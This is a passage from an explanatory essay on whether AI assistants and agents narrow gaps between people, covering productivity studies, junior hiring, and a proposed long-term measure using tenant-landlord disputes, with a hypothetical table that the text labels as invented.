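Later experiments have also had mixed results on whether AI narrows the gaps between people. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers and found that those with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with larger gains for the less experienced. The weakest law students likewise improved most with GPT-4. But when people wrote instructions for AI agents that negotiated for them, their results varied more than when they did the negotiating themselves.

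Sharp and colleagues think the gains for weaker users may not last once agents do whole jobs with little human input. Skill might matter less, because an agent that understands plain requests needs less instruction, or it might matter more, because someone who can direct 50 agents well gains 50 times over.

AI that helps beginners can also reduce how many of them an employer needs. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which companies in industries exposed to AI hired fewer junior staff, while employment of senior staff held steady or grew.

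### What a measure of keeping pace would need

Sharp and colleagues call technologies such as automated negotiation "largely unmeasured". They suggest tracking how many people use agents at each income level, how free agents perform against paid ones on standard tasks, and which kind wins when the two compete. These figures would help, but they would measure tools and skill rather than leverage.

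Researchers could measure this better by following both sides of the same kind of dispute for several years. In disputes over heating, for example, they would record which tools the tenant and landlord used, whether the landlord made the repair and how easily he could have found another tenant. They would also need to include tenants who never complained, because tools may change who complains. To find out what a tool added, they could offer it first to tenants in randomly chosen districts.

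| Tenants who got the repair | With an agent | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 60% | 50% |
| Third year | 35% | 30% |

In these invented results, the agent helps in both years, and a survey would probably show more tenants using one by the third. But tenants with an agent in the third year do worse than tenants without one did in the first. Researchers would then have to find out why, since landlords might have better agents or a housing shortage might have made tenants easier to replace.

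None of the surveys above follows both sides of a dispute in this way. Courts and tribunals already record who brought each case and how it ended, so they could also ask both sides whether they used AI. Researchers would still have to find the tenants who stayed silent and check a few months later whether the heating worked.
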